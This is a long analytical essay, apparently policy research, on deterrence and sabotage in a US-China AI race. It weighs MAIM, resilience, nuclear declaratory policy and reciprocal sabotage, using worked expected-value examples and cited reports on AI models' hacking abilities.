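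Tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race, provide a little evidence. Abecassis reports that in two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped development altogether. He notes that the sample is small and that players risk nothing real. Still, the results fit neither side of the debate very well. Under MAIM, the prospect of sabotage is meant to deter the race, but it did not do so in these games. Repeated sabotage also settled into what Abecassis calls a stable dynamic, rather than the hair trigger that the RAND paper warns of.

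Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might back down if they expected to lose a huge investment, even if the average outcome favored racing. He prefers red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which rivals could monitor and block more easily.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) partly defend MAIM, arguing that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. But they expect security at major projects to improve. If projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missile attacks would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

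### Reasons to hold back

The critics say both that threats of sabotage are not credible and that states would be too quick to carry them out, and these claims are in some tension. Mazarr recalls that the RAND authors thought neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If leaders would reason this way, the fear of escalation already restrains a saboteur, even without a special force protecting the AI program.

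Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not work, and that the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or very fast recursion.

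The temptation to sabotage first depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would force a government to choose between attacking and losing everything. He also sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders currently expect such a moment, but he accepts that they could come to believe in one and that the belief alone might make them attack.

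## The view that resilience can take the place of a second strike

A rival would gain little from sabotaging an AI program that could keep running through an attack or resume work within days, even if the victim never found out who was responsible. Several RAND researchers, including two of the three who warned of a hair trigger, therefore want governments to protect their AI programs, whereas MAIM would leave them exposed.

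### An analogue of guaranteed retaliation

Mazarr tentatively proposes a version he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" by relying on the kind of first strike that MAD was supposed to make pointless. He admits that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their senior leaders always knew that large nuclear strikes were futile.

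Mazarr's alternative has four elements, starting with the promises not to preempt. He thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for these promises to work alone, but they could lead to cooperation on dangers that both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs and its ability to trace attacks, and would keep investing to avoid falling far behind.

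The fourth element, resilience, is the centerpiece. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing, and hardening the parts of the AI program, actively defending them against cyber and physical attack, and adding redundancy. For example, a company might store copies of its model weights in several places and arrange for a training run to move to another data center if the first one lost power. Mazarr also wants the rest of society to become harder to disrupt, with much better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, and practice in operating with damaged systems.

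Resilience would do some of what missile submarines did. An attacker that cannot knock out a program has no advantage in striking first, and a government whose program is still running can take weeks to investigate whether a failed training run was sabotage. But resilience does not harm the attacker. Nikita Lalwani told the careers organization 80,000 Hours, in an interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, that a first strike "would be suicidal" as long as both nuclear powers could credibly retaliate. A saboteur who attacked a resilient AI program would only waste effort, and could try again next month.

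Sabotage is worthwhile when V(D) > c + ρR, so without the risk of retaliation, V(D) only has to exceed c. In the earlier example, a five-month delay was worth 40 to the attacker, and only the risk of retaliation made that too little to justify sabotage. Without that risk, the same delay would be more than enough, because c is only 10. Resilience would have to cut the delay to about five weeks before the attack stopped being worthwhile.

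In addition to resilience, Mazarr wants to preserve an ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. Resilient Equilibrium therefore combines denial and punishment. Mazarr does not specify the tools or when a government should use them, although much of a second strike's function would depend on those details.

### What protection would cost

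Mueller, a co-author of the hair-trigger warning, treats protection as one of three ways to avert attacks on AI development. His chapter appeared in a 2025 collection on the AGI race, alongside Perry World House's *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*. The three approaches correspond roughly to denial, punishment and positive incentives:

- **Protect and preempt.** A state makes attacks unlikely to succeed and limits the damage from those that do.
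- **Threaten and respond.** A state makes attacks too costly by promising to retaliate.
- **Reassure and reward.** A state makes peace more attractive to its rival, for instance through transparency or technology exchanges between companies.

Protection includes interception, concealment and deception, hardening, redundancy (possibly shared among allies), and the capacity to rebuild. Hardening a data center against missiles is very different from hardening software against hackers or employees against bribery or assassination. Mueller also counts preemption as protection, because a state can protect its program by destroying an enemy's means of attack before the enemy uses them. Denial can therefore involve force, and he warns that preemption could start a major war.

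A protective measure works whether or not the rival believes anyone's promises, because it is already in place when the rival decides whether to attack. For the same reason, its owner must spend money and lose some efficiency to tighter security and duplicated equipment in advance, even if no attack ever comes. Mueller notes that these losses will seem more serious to people who place a high value on reaching AGI first. In the United States, private companies own most of the program, and they may resist such sacrifices if they are not convinced of the danger.

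Partial protection may also help little, because an AI program has many weak points and an enemy can choose the ones its owner has neglected. A company might guard its model weights perfectly and still depend on one electrical substation. Mueller recommends exercises in which experts play the attacker, since the most important weaknesses may not be obvious.

He adds in a footnote that deterrence by denial works only if attacking is not cheap. In conventional warfare almost everything is expensive, so a poor chance of success is usually enough to discourage an attack. Some attacks on AI would cost very little, so a state has little reason not to try them, even if they will probably fail. Resilience would still limit the damage from these attacks, but it might not reduce their number.

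According to Mueller, crippling the extensive American AI industry with physical attacks would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, and no state could bomb American data centers anonymously. Attacks subtle enough to conceal may achieve less. An attacker facing a dispersed program with plenty of spare capacity must therefore choose between a quiet operation that causes a short delay and a large one that could bring military retaliation. In the inequality, resilience lowers D for covert attacks, and any attack big enough to cause a long delay has a higher ρ.

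Combining resilience with existing military forces comes closer to a second strike than resilience alone. The military forces would supply the punishment, while resilience would push a determined attacker toward the kind of attack that a government might actually punish. The combination would fail if a subtle attack could still cause a long delay. For example, corrupting model weights so that the damage spread unnoticed into every backup would take few resources and be hard to trace, and spare data centers would not help much.

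### Riding out a rival's AI

Riding out a nuclear attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching missiles on the first warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to the period in which states are developing AGI. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster however the AGI race turns out, and to keep as many options as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it.

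Their strategy has two parts: protecting the American AI industry, and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolve. The second kind of resilience protects the country from its rival's AI, and it addresses the fear that would lead a government to sabotage its rival.

In the earlier example of a government watching a rival's project, the government's threshold for attacking rose from 6% to 30% if it could still respond after the rival had succeeded. A government that expected to cope with whatever its rival's AI produced could be equally patient.

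Nuclear weapons may already provide much of this protection. *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* argues that even a country with AGI would find it extremely difficult to invade and conquer a nuclear-armed state that had configured its forces properly. The defender could also respond to coercion over sufficiently important matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. If this is right, governments mainly need to believe that they could survive losing the race. Mueller therefore advises the country leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. He concedes that AI companies have more influence over such beliefs than the US government does, and that companies seeking investment have good reason to promise a great deal.

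An attack could come from the leading country as well as the trailing one. Mueller, citing Burdette and Demelash in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a state that already had AGI might attack other programs to preserve its advantage. A country that had fallen behind would then need both kinds of resilience, because it would be protecting its AI program from a rival with better AI.

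*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, says that Frelinger and Mueller reject attacks of the kind MAIM envisages, recommend a new Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, and describe their approach as relatively low-cost. The reviewer doubts that it would be cheap, because hardening and duplicating facilities would use up money and engineering time during a race. That is plausible, and Mueller's own chapter makes a similar point about the cost of protection.

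The reviewer's more serious objection is that defenders might not develop countermeasures in time if AI began improving itself very quickly. A country that survived the transition would then only have postponed its defeat. Mazarr and MAIM's supporters also disagree about how fast the transition would be. A country would have time to adapt to a gradual transition, but in a sudden one it would have to rely on the defenses it already had, including its nuclear forces.

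The reviewer also sees a contradiction in doubting that spies could tell when a rival was close to AGI while expecting a new intelligence center to spot dangerous applications early. But a country that wants to use AI to find submarines has to build sensors and put them in the sea, which is easier to notice than a change in what a data center is computing. The objection is stronger for cyber weapons, which leave far fewer traces before their first use.

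### Whether hardening would provoke an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja oppose drastic hardening because it could alarm rivals. A rival that sees data centers going underground cannot easily tell whether their owner fears sabotage or wants the freedom to bid for dominance. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises the same problem for AGI Rideout, suggesting that Beijing might interpret protective measures as preparation for a technological monopoly.

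The danger would be greatest during construction, when the program was still vulnerable but would not be for much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country B sees a 20% chance that country A will eventually bid for dominance, which would do B 1,000 units of harm. B can attack only once. It would lose 60 units by attacking and have an 80% chance of ending the bid for good. If A's program stays equally vulnerable, B can wait and attack only if the bid comes, for an expected loss of 52 units. Attacking immediately would mean an expected loss of 100 units, because B would lose the 60 whether or not A ever intended a bid.

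Now suppose A starts work on protected sites that will reduce the chance of a successful attack to 10%. B's expected loss from waiting rises to 192, while the loss from attacking immediately stays at 100. B had preferred to wait, but now has reason to attack before A finishes the work. The example exaggerates this incentive because it assumes that one successful attack ends A's bid permanently, whereas real sabotage might only delay it.

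Hardening could also leave missiles as the only remaining threat, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned, and concealment would make this worse. They imagine a state that knows its rival has started hiding advanced projects and wrongly concludes that one of them is in a particular data center. Firing missiles at the site could lead to nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the situation might become unstable even if only one frightened state found that it could no longer do sufficient damage by quieter means, such as cyberattacks.

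Mueller answers the general worry about provocation by arguing that most protective measures provide little offensive military power. Backup power for a data center would not make a neighbor less safe in the way that more tanks would. This is a good answer to a rival that fears being attacked with the protective equipment, but it does not fully answer MAIM's supporters, who are worried about the AI that the equipment protects.

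A better argument for resilience is that a state has less reason to hurry if nobody can stop its program by surprise. As the RAND critics argued, the threat of sabotage encourages a state to reach superintelligence before its rivals can act. A well-protected state could spend longer on safety tests, or wait for negotiations, without worrying that a rival would destroy its work in the meantime. Mazarr expects resilience and rough equality in AI to assure both countries that neither could suddenly impose its will on the other.

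This removes one reason to hurry, but the state may still want to win. Protecting A's program also doesn't reassure B that A will behave well, whereas being able to withstand A's AI would reassure B. In the example above, if B's defenses reduced the harm from A's dominance to 200, B's expected loss would be 40 from waiting and 68 from attacking immediately, so B would do better to wait even though A would soon have protected sites. Hardening is therefore safest when both countries already expect to survive losing the race, and most dangerous when one protects its data centers while the other still believes it would not survive losing.

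Rivals' reactions would also depend on the protective measure. Keeping extra copies of model weights would probably alarm nobody, while a buried data center would require years of visible digging. A secret data center is the most provocative, because rivals that discover it will wonder what else they have missed. Mazarr recommends both concealing parts of the AI program and reassuring rivals through transparency, which are in tension. Arnold criticizes MAIM in AI Frontiers, arguing that states cannot reliably observe one another's progress. His criticism would be even stronger if they all began hiding their facilities.

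Missile submarines suggest a partial solution. Their crews hid their positions at sea, but each superpower had a fairly good idea of how many submarines the other owned. A state could disclose how much computing power it had and how it was using it, while keeping the locations of its backups secret. Rivals would know roughly what the program could do without learning how to destroy all of it. They would still need a way to check the disclosures, which is much harder than counting submarines.

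Other writers would instead base an agreement on vulnerability. *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, recommends that countries deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which they could destroy each other's computing power. Under the plan, states also delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. This openness would reduce some of the uncertainty that makes sabotage dangerous, but it requires far more cooperation than the promises not to preempt that Mazarr proposes.

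A government might also find it difficult to keep its AI industry vulnerable. Mueller observes that the American industry is so large, and has so many redundant parts, that deliberately leaving it exposed enough to reassure a rival would be a serious physical and political problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that companies could use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software. Training may also come to depend less on huge data centers as algorithms and hardware improve. Some resilience would then develop without any government choosing it as a strategy, and rivals would have to adjust to it.

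Governments could improve their ability to trace covert attacks without settling any of this. Mueller considers that ability unequivocally desirable. It would make a saboteur less confident of escaping punishment but would not make a dangerous project harder to stop.

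## The view that retaliation outside AI takes its place

A country whose AI program has been sabotaged can retaliate with whatever the attack left intact, including its missiles, hackers, trade policy and nuclear weapons, just as it could if the target had been a dam. On this view, a state's second strike lies in these other means, so it survives the loss of the AI program.

### Threatening more than the program is worth

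Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotaged an American AI project, while hardening its projects and hiding how advanced they were. Rivals would struggle to judge where to strike and how the United States might respond. This uncertainty is compatible with the advance commitment if rivals are sure that the response would be severe but unsure what form it would take. Wildeford and Delaney admit that the strategy is risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The strategy would also keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory in AI, so it would protect a bid for dominance as well as an ordinary program.

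Mueller makes a more cautious case for threats in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States already pays for armed forces designed to be able to fight China, and threatening to use them could be cheaper than hardening an entire AI industry.

Mueller thinks that to deter sabotage, a state would have to threaten something the attacker valued more than its own AI program. An attacker that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its program to stop the leader's.

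Existing nuclear forces probably do a lot to discourage large attacks. Nobody can be sure that a president would use nuclear weapons over bombed data centers, but the weapons are so destructive that even a small chance of their use is alarming. Mueller thinks the same is true of China, despite its smaller arsenal. He is also certain that some attacks would be too subtle, limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response, though neither side could know the exact threshold in advance.

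### What Washington and Beijing have declared

Wildeford and Delaney rely on the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of declaratory policy, which is what a government announces about when it would use its weapons. They read the review as declaring that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, but the key passage is broader and vaguer. Like the 2010 review, it reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", but it added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on American or allied civilians and infrastructure. A cyberattack that blacked out much of the country might qualify, while a ruined training run almost certainly would not. A missile strike on a data center is somewhere in between.

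Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) reports that two of the review's main authors said the addition only gave more examples and did not change when a president might order a nuclear strike. But an analysis published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, called the new wording unprecedented.

The policy has outlasted two changes of administration. The Biden administration's 2022 review also allowed the first use of nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear strategic attack (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). In 2026 the Pentagon decided on a less formal "nuclear strategy review", led by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy. Colby had told the Senate in March that the first Trump term's declaratory policy was "very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess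 Strategic Numbers*. In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed that the declaratory policy would stay the same.

The weapons may change, however. Colby wants more limited nuclear options for regional wars and a strategy suited to "non-existential" American interests (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2026). Such options might make a nuclear threat over a smaller matter more credible. Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, objected in November that leaders might see these weapons as more usable, which would make nuclear war more likely (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*).

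For lesser responses, the most relevant document is the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which promises, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." CSIS, in *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, welcomed this sentence and criticized proportional responses as a waste of American strength. But the sentence doesn't commit the government to any particular response. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report from the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that the United States still lacks a credible deterrent to Chinese hacking of its critical networks, despite these declarations and a vast arsenal.

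China's nuclear policy is much more restrictive. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", according to the official English wording in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). A defense ministry spokesperson repeated the policy in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026). In October China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that the policy had not changed and would not change, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026).

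If China crippled an American AI project, the United States could threaten a nuclear response without contradicting its own policy, at least if the attack was serious enough. China could not respond the same way to non-nuclear sabotage by the United States without breaking its no-first-use pledge. The pledge does not limit China's use of hackers, trade policy or conventional missiles. An American president might not want to risk a city on China keeping its pledge, but the pledge would still make a Chinese nuclear threat over sabotage less credible.

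### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive a rival's superintelligence

This approach assumes that the forces outside AI will keep working, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that they might not. They describe two levels of advantage that AI could bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents remained intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat their nuclear deterrents too.

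Fearon doubts that the second level is achievable. In his chapter of the same collection as Mueller's, he argues that a state would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. Greater intelligence would not solve this, because the AI's data would not contain the missing information. For example, if a general chose a plan of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, an AI could not know the plan before the order went out.

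Suppose a country has 12 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 12 is only about 54%. One surviving submarine could be enough to retaliate, since it could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who joined Lalwani in Luisa Rodriguez's 80,000 Hours interview.

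The defender would also adapt. Fearon mentions decoys, disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, and printing codes on paper. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. Against a very good missile defense, a state could use weapons that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country. He admits that some of these measures would themselves be dangerous.

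Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly agree, but think a lot depends on timing. If AI improved faster than states could adapt, there could be periods when a nuclear force was vulnerable. Many countermeasures are simple, such as hanging netting over roads to hide mobile launchers, so a country with a disabled AI program could still use them. But it would have to know it needed them. It would easily notice a rival covering the seabed with sensors, but might see no sign that a rival had become much better at analyzing its existing satellite images.

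If Fearon is right, a state whose program has been disabled while its rival keeps advancing may lose wealth and influence, but the rival still cannot safely invade it. The state can then take its time responding, and may decide that a few lost months are not worth a crisis.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the sabotaged state's ability to retaliate could be temporary. Every month of waiting would bring the rival closer to being able to ignore threats, so the state would have reason to act before it had finished investigating. Its weapons would have survived the attack, but it would have lost the ability to wait, which is one of the main benefits of a survivable nuclear force.

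The third situation is subnuclear dominance. The rival might be able to defeat conventional missiles and cyberattacks, and its economy might grow too large for sanctions to work, but it would still be vulnerable to nuclear weapons. Fearon himself thinks that one-sided advances in AI could greatly help conventional military operations for a time. The state whose AI program was sabotaged would then have only the threat of nuclear retaliation, which is the least credible response to sabotage.

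### Why the punishment is hard to get right

Even if the weapons work, the attacker has to believe that the victim would use them. The chance of retaliation in the earlier inequality, ρ, has two parts: a, the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and w, the chance that it then carries out the threat. Sabotage therefore pays if

V(D) > c + awR

A victim can try to strengthen its deterrent by threatening a harsher punishment, which raises R. But harsher punishments are usually more dangerous to carry out, because the attacker can retaliate, so w tends to fall. A milder threat is easier to believe, but the punishment may do too little harm to deter the attacker. If the victim cannot identify the attacker, a is zero and no threat has a deterrent effect.

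In a hypothetical case, a covert attack costs a program three months. Hackers alter the software that handles faulty chips, and the company spends weeks blaming its own engineers before it finds the tampering and repeats the work. Nobody has died, and intelligence agencies suspect a rival government but cannot be certain.

Suppose the attacker gains 30 from the delay and loses 10 by carrying out the operation. To deter the attack, the expected loss from retaliation must be more than 20. The attacker puts its chance of being identified at 50%. The other numbers in the table are also invented and describe what the attacker expects.

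| Response | Harm to the attacker | Chance that the victim would do it after identifying the attacker | Expected cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expelling diplomats | 2 | 95% | About 1 |
| Sanctions | 20 | 60% | 6 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 40 | 40% | 8 |
| Missile strike on a data center | 200 | 5% | 5 |
| Nuclear strike | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

Threatening expulsions, sanctions or a cyberattack is not enough to deter sabotage. Expulsions are quick and almost certain, but the saboteur would have expected them when it approved the operation. Sanctions hurt more, but they also hurt the victim's own companies. They work best if allies join in, and allies may want to see evidence that the victim would rather keep secret. A cyberattack on ports or power plants would do more harm than sanctions, but the saboteur could respond in kind, and the victim would use up methods it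 might need in a war.

A missile strike would probably kill people on the territory of a nuclear power in response to an attack that killed nobody. A nuclear strike would be even more disproportionate. Liang reports that Colby has made a similar complaint about relying on large nuclear attacks in regional wars, saying the consequences could be "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". Colby thought political leaders would more likely refuse.

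But the nuclear row is extremely sensitive to the chance of a nuclear response, which nobody can measure. If the attacker put that chance at slightly more than 1 in 250, rather than 1 in 10,000, this threat alone would be enough to deter an attack. This sensitivity is the strongest reason to take massive retaliation seriously, but it is also why an attacker might dismiss the threat, since a government that wants to go ahead can easily persuade itself that the smaller number is right.

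Better attribution would help more reliably. In the example, sanctions and a cyberattack together carry an expected penalty of 14 for the attacker. Raising the chance of identifying the attacker from 50% to 90% would increase that to about 25 without making either threat harsher, and the operation would no longer be worthwhile.

Mueller lists several ways to make a limited threat more credible. Leaders can make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or place data centers near civilians so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers far from cities. Each proposal suits its purpose, since Mueller is describing how to deter an attack and Hendrycks and colleagues want attacks to stay limited.

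A precise red line is easier to believe, but an attacker can go right up to it. If a government promised to retaliate for any attack that delayed its AI program by at least six months, it would almost be inviting a five-month delay. A vaguer promise avoids this problem, but the attacker may doubt that the government means it. Automatic retaliation would remove that doubt, but it would be dangerous because the attacker might have imitated someone else, and the retaliation would then hit the wrong party.

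Some punishments are credible because the victim would want to carry them out anyway. For instance, a government that discovered a supplier had tampered with its equipment would probably ban that supplier even if it had never threatened to. But such punishments are rarely painful enough to deter a state that sees a large benefit in delaying its rival.

Threatening a convincing punishment for theft is even harder. In a comment replying to Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM said that stealing model weights is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But the victim still has its model, and its own spies are probably trying to steal weights too.

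### What credible retaliation would do to MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney object to MAIM on the grounds that a credible threat to retaliate for sabotage would also deter the sabotage it relies on. If fear of nuclear war kept China from stopping an American bid for dominance, the bid would go ahead.

A moderate threat might not have this effect, because stopping a bid is worth much more to the attacker than delaying an ordinary program. In the example, an expected punishment of 25 is enough to prevent an attack that gains a three-month delay worth 30, but it would do almost nothing to discourage a government that believed it was preventing 1,000 units of harm. Even if that government was sure of being identified, it would hold back only if it saw at least about a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation. Sanctions and cyberattacks could therefore discourage opportunistic sabotage while leaving MAIM's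 main threat in place.

Fearon's account of nuclear crises supports the same conclusion. He compares them to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win even if it is weaker. North Korea can deter an invasion partly because Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. A state that has lost three months of AI progress has much less at stake than a rival that believes it is fighting for survival.

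However, this sorting depends on what the attacker believes. A government that mistakes a commercial training run for a bid for dominance will attack despite a threat of punishment that should have deterred it. MAIM's supporters could try to reduce this danger by promising retaliation only for attacks on projects that inspectors had cleared, which would also give states a reason to allow inspections.

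The strategy that Wildeford and Delaney describe would make it harder to treat ordinary AI programs differently from bids for dominance. Its threat of massive retaliation is meant to deter attacks on both, and hiding the progress of American AI would make it harder for a rival to tell them apart.

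## Whether sabotage can be answered with sabotage

The most proportionate answer to sabotage would be to sabotage the attacker's AI program in return. This would usually kill nobody, and unlike nuclear retaliation, it would leave the victim better off, because a state that has lost six months of AI progress recovers its place in the race if its rival loses six months too. The victim would often want to respond this way even if it had never threatened to, so an attacker should find the threat fairly easy to believe.

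Wohlstetter's hurdles for bombers also apply here. The means of sabotage must survive the attack and get into the attacker's program, leaders must decide to use them, and the damage must matter to the attacker.

### What an attack on data centers leaves intact

A state can normally still retaliate after its AI program is sabotaged, because its spies, military hackers and missile crews don't work in the buildings where companies train their models. But if the state uses AI models to do its hacking, it could lose part of its ability to retaliate along with the program.

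Models now have much of this ability, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title, made by OpenAI, broke in without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

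The test of GPT-6.2 Astra was easier than a real attack on a rival's AI laboratory would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A laboratory whose government had just sabotaged another country's program would presumably have people watching its network. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also switched off for the test, but a government using its own models could do the same.

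Even so, the low cost suggests the exception is narrower than it first appears. Running a hacking model, at about $11 an hour, takes very little computing power compared with training a new one. A state that had lost its largest data centers could run a finished model on a few surviving servers, as long as it still had an intact copy of the weights. Sabotaging a training run delays the next model but doesn't affect existing ones. An attacker would have to corrupt every copy of the weights, or destroy nearly all the chips that could run them, to take away the victim's AI hackers.

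A long delay could still make those hackers obsolete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models could defeat a much better protected network. Suppose sabotage left a country with models no better than GPT-5.6 Sol for a year, while the attacker used newer models to find and fix weaknesses in its own networks. The victim's surviving models might no longer be able to get in, which would be another reason to retaliate early.

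The victim could also use other people's models. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the combination of freely available hacking software, illegal resellers, and cheap, capable open models that anyone can download. However, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses in organizations that had neglected basic security, and a leading AI laboratory should be harder to enter.

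Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the danger comes from the whole system, which includes the model, the software around it, its tools and its freedom to act. If so, a state might replace a lost model with a somewhat worse one and keep the rest of the system. The paper also finds that AI can carry out much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. Booz Allen is a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but its description fits the British results.

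States that hand more of their hacking to AI models could, at fairly low cost, protect their ability to retaliate by continuing to train human hackers and keeping tested copies of the models on separate military computers. Those computers would be a modest counterpart to missile submarines, but they would preserve only the ability to attack and do little to restore the AI program.

### Getting into the attacker's program

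The attacker knows when it will strike, so it can prepare for the victim's retaliation. In the weeks before, it can make extra backups, search its networks for intruders, change passwords and disconnect its most important training run from outside networks.

Hackers try to get into important networks long before they need to do any damage. CSIS's *Red Kraken* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group whose access to American infrastructure appeared to be preparation for disruption in a crisis. A country could similarly enter a rival's AI laboratories in peacetime and wait.

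Secret access to a rival's training cluster makes a poor deterrent because its owner cannot demonstrate it safely. The United States could test a submarine missile in public without revealing where its submarines were. A government that proved it could get into a rival's cluster would probably lose that access as soon as the rival's engineers found the way in. Without proof, the rival has to guess what the government could do and may underestimate it.

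Access can also disappear before it is used, because a routine software update may happen to close the gap. A government that fears losing its access has a reason to use it soon, even if it would rather wait. After an attack, the victim may find and close the way in, leaving the government less able to threaten another.

CSIS used a war game to explore the related problem of choosing between targets. In an imagined 2027 crisis over Taiwan, a bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten areas of attack, including ports, freight rail and airports. Real governments face similar limits. Hackers who spend a year getting into an AI laboratory cannot spend that year getting into a port, and a government that expects a war may not want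 to use up its best access in revenge for a ruined training run.

More destructive methods avoid some of these difficulties, but Mazarr and the other RAND critics doubted that non-nuclear strikes could reach enough targets. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, suggested that malware that destroys chips might not do much better. A country's AI chips differ in design, sit in many places and belong to several companies, and an operator who noticed the attack could limit the damage by turning off the power. The original attacker would have faced the same obstacles. If the two programs had similar weaknesses and the attacker still found a way to cause a long delay, the victim might too.

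A state whose AI program is sabotaged may not be able to respond in kind. Barnett and Scher worry that a regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if states can see into each other's projects and have a good chance of disrupting them. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. If one country dispersed and concealed its program while the other kept a few enormous sites, only the first could make a serious threat of sabotage.

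### Whether the attacker would mind

Even if the victim overcomes all of this and delays the attacker's program by as long as its own was delayed, the deterrent effect depends on how much the attacker had to lose. Sabotage is worthwhile for the attacker if V(D) > c + ρR, so retaliation deters it only if ρ, the chance of retaliation, is greater than (V(D) − c)/R. In the table, c is always 10 and the other numbers are invented.

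| Attacker | Value of delaying the victim, V(D) | Harm from an equal delay in return, R | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader attacking a laggard | 40 | 200 | More than 15% |
| One of two equals | 100 | 150 | More than 60% |
| A laggard attacking a leader | 200 | 80 | Even certainty is not enough |
| A state with no frontier program | 150 | 5 | Even certainty is not enough |

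Between equals that care only about who is ahead, the threat of retaliation is weak. An attacker that gains a twelve-month lead and then loses twelve months is back where it started, apart from the cost of the operation. R would then be 100, the same as V(D), and to deter the attack, retaliation would have to be more than 90% likely. The table puts R at 150 because the attacker's companies would also lose sales and any third country in the race would catch up with both programs. The more an attacker values AI for ordinary purposes, the more the threat of reciprocal sabotage deters it. Even then, the response has to come before the attacker finishes a decisive AI system.

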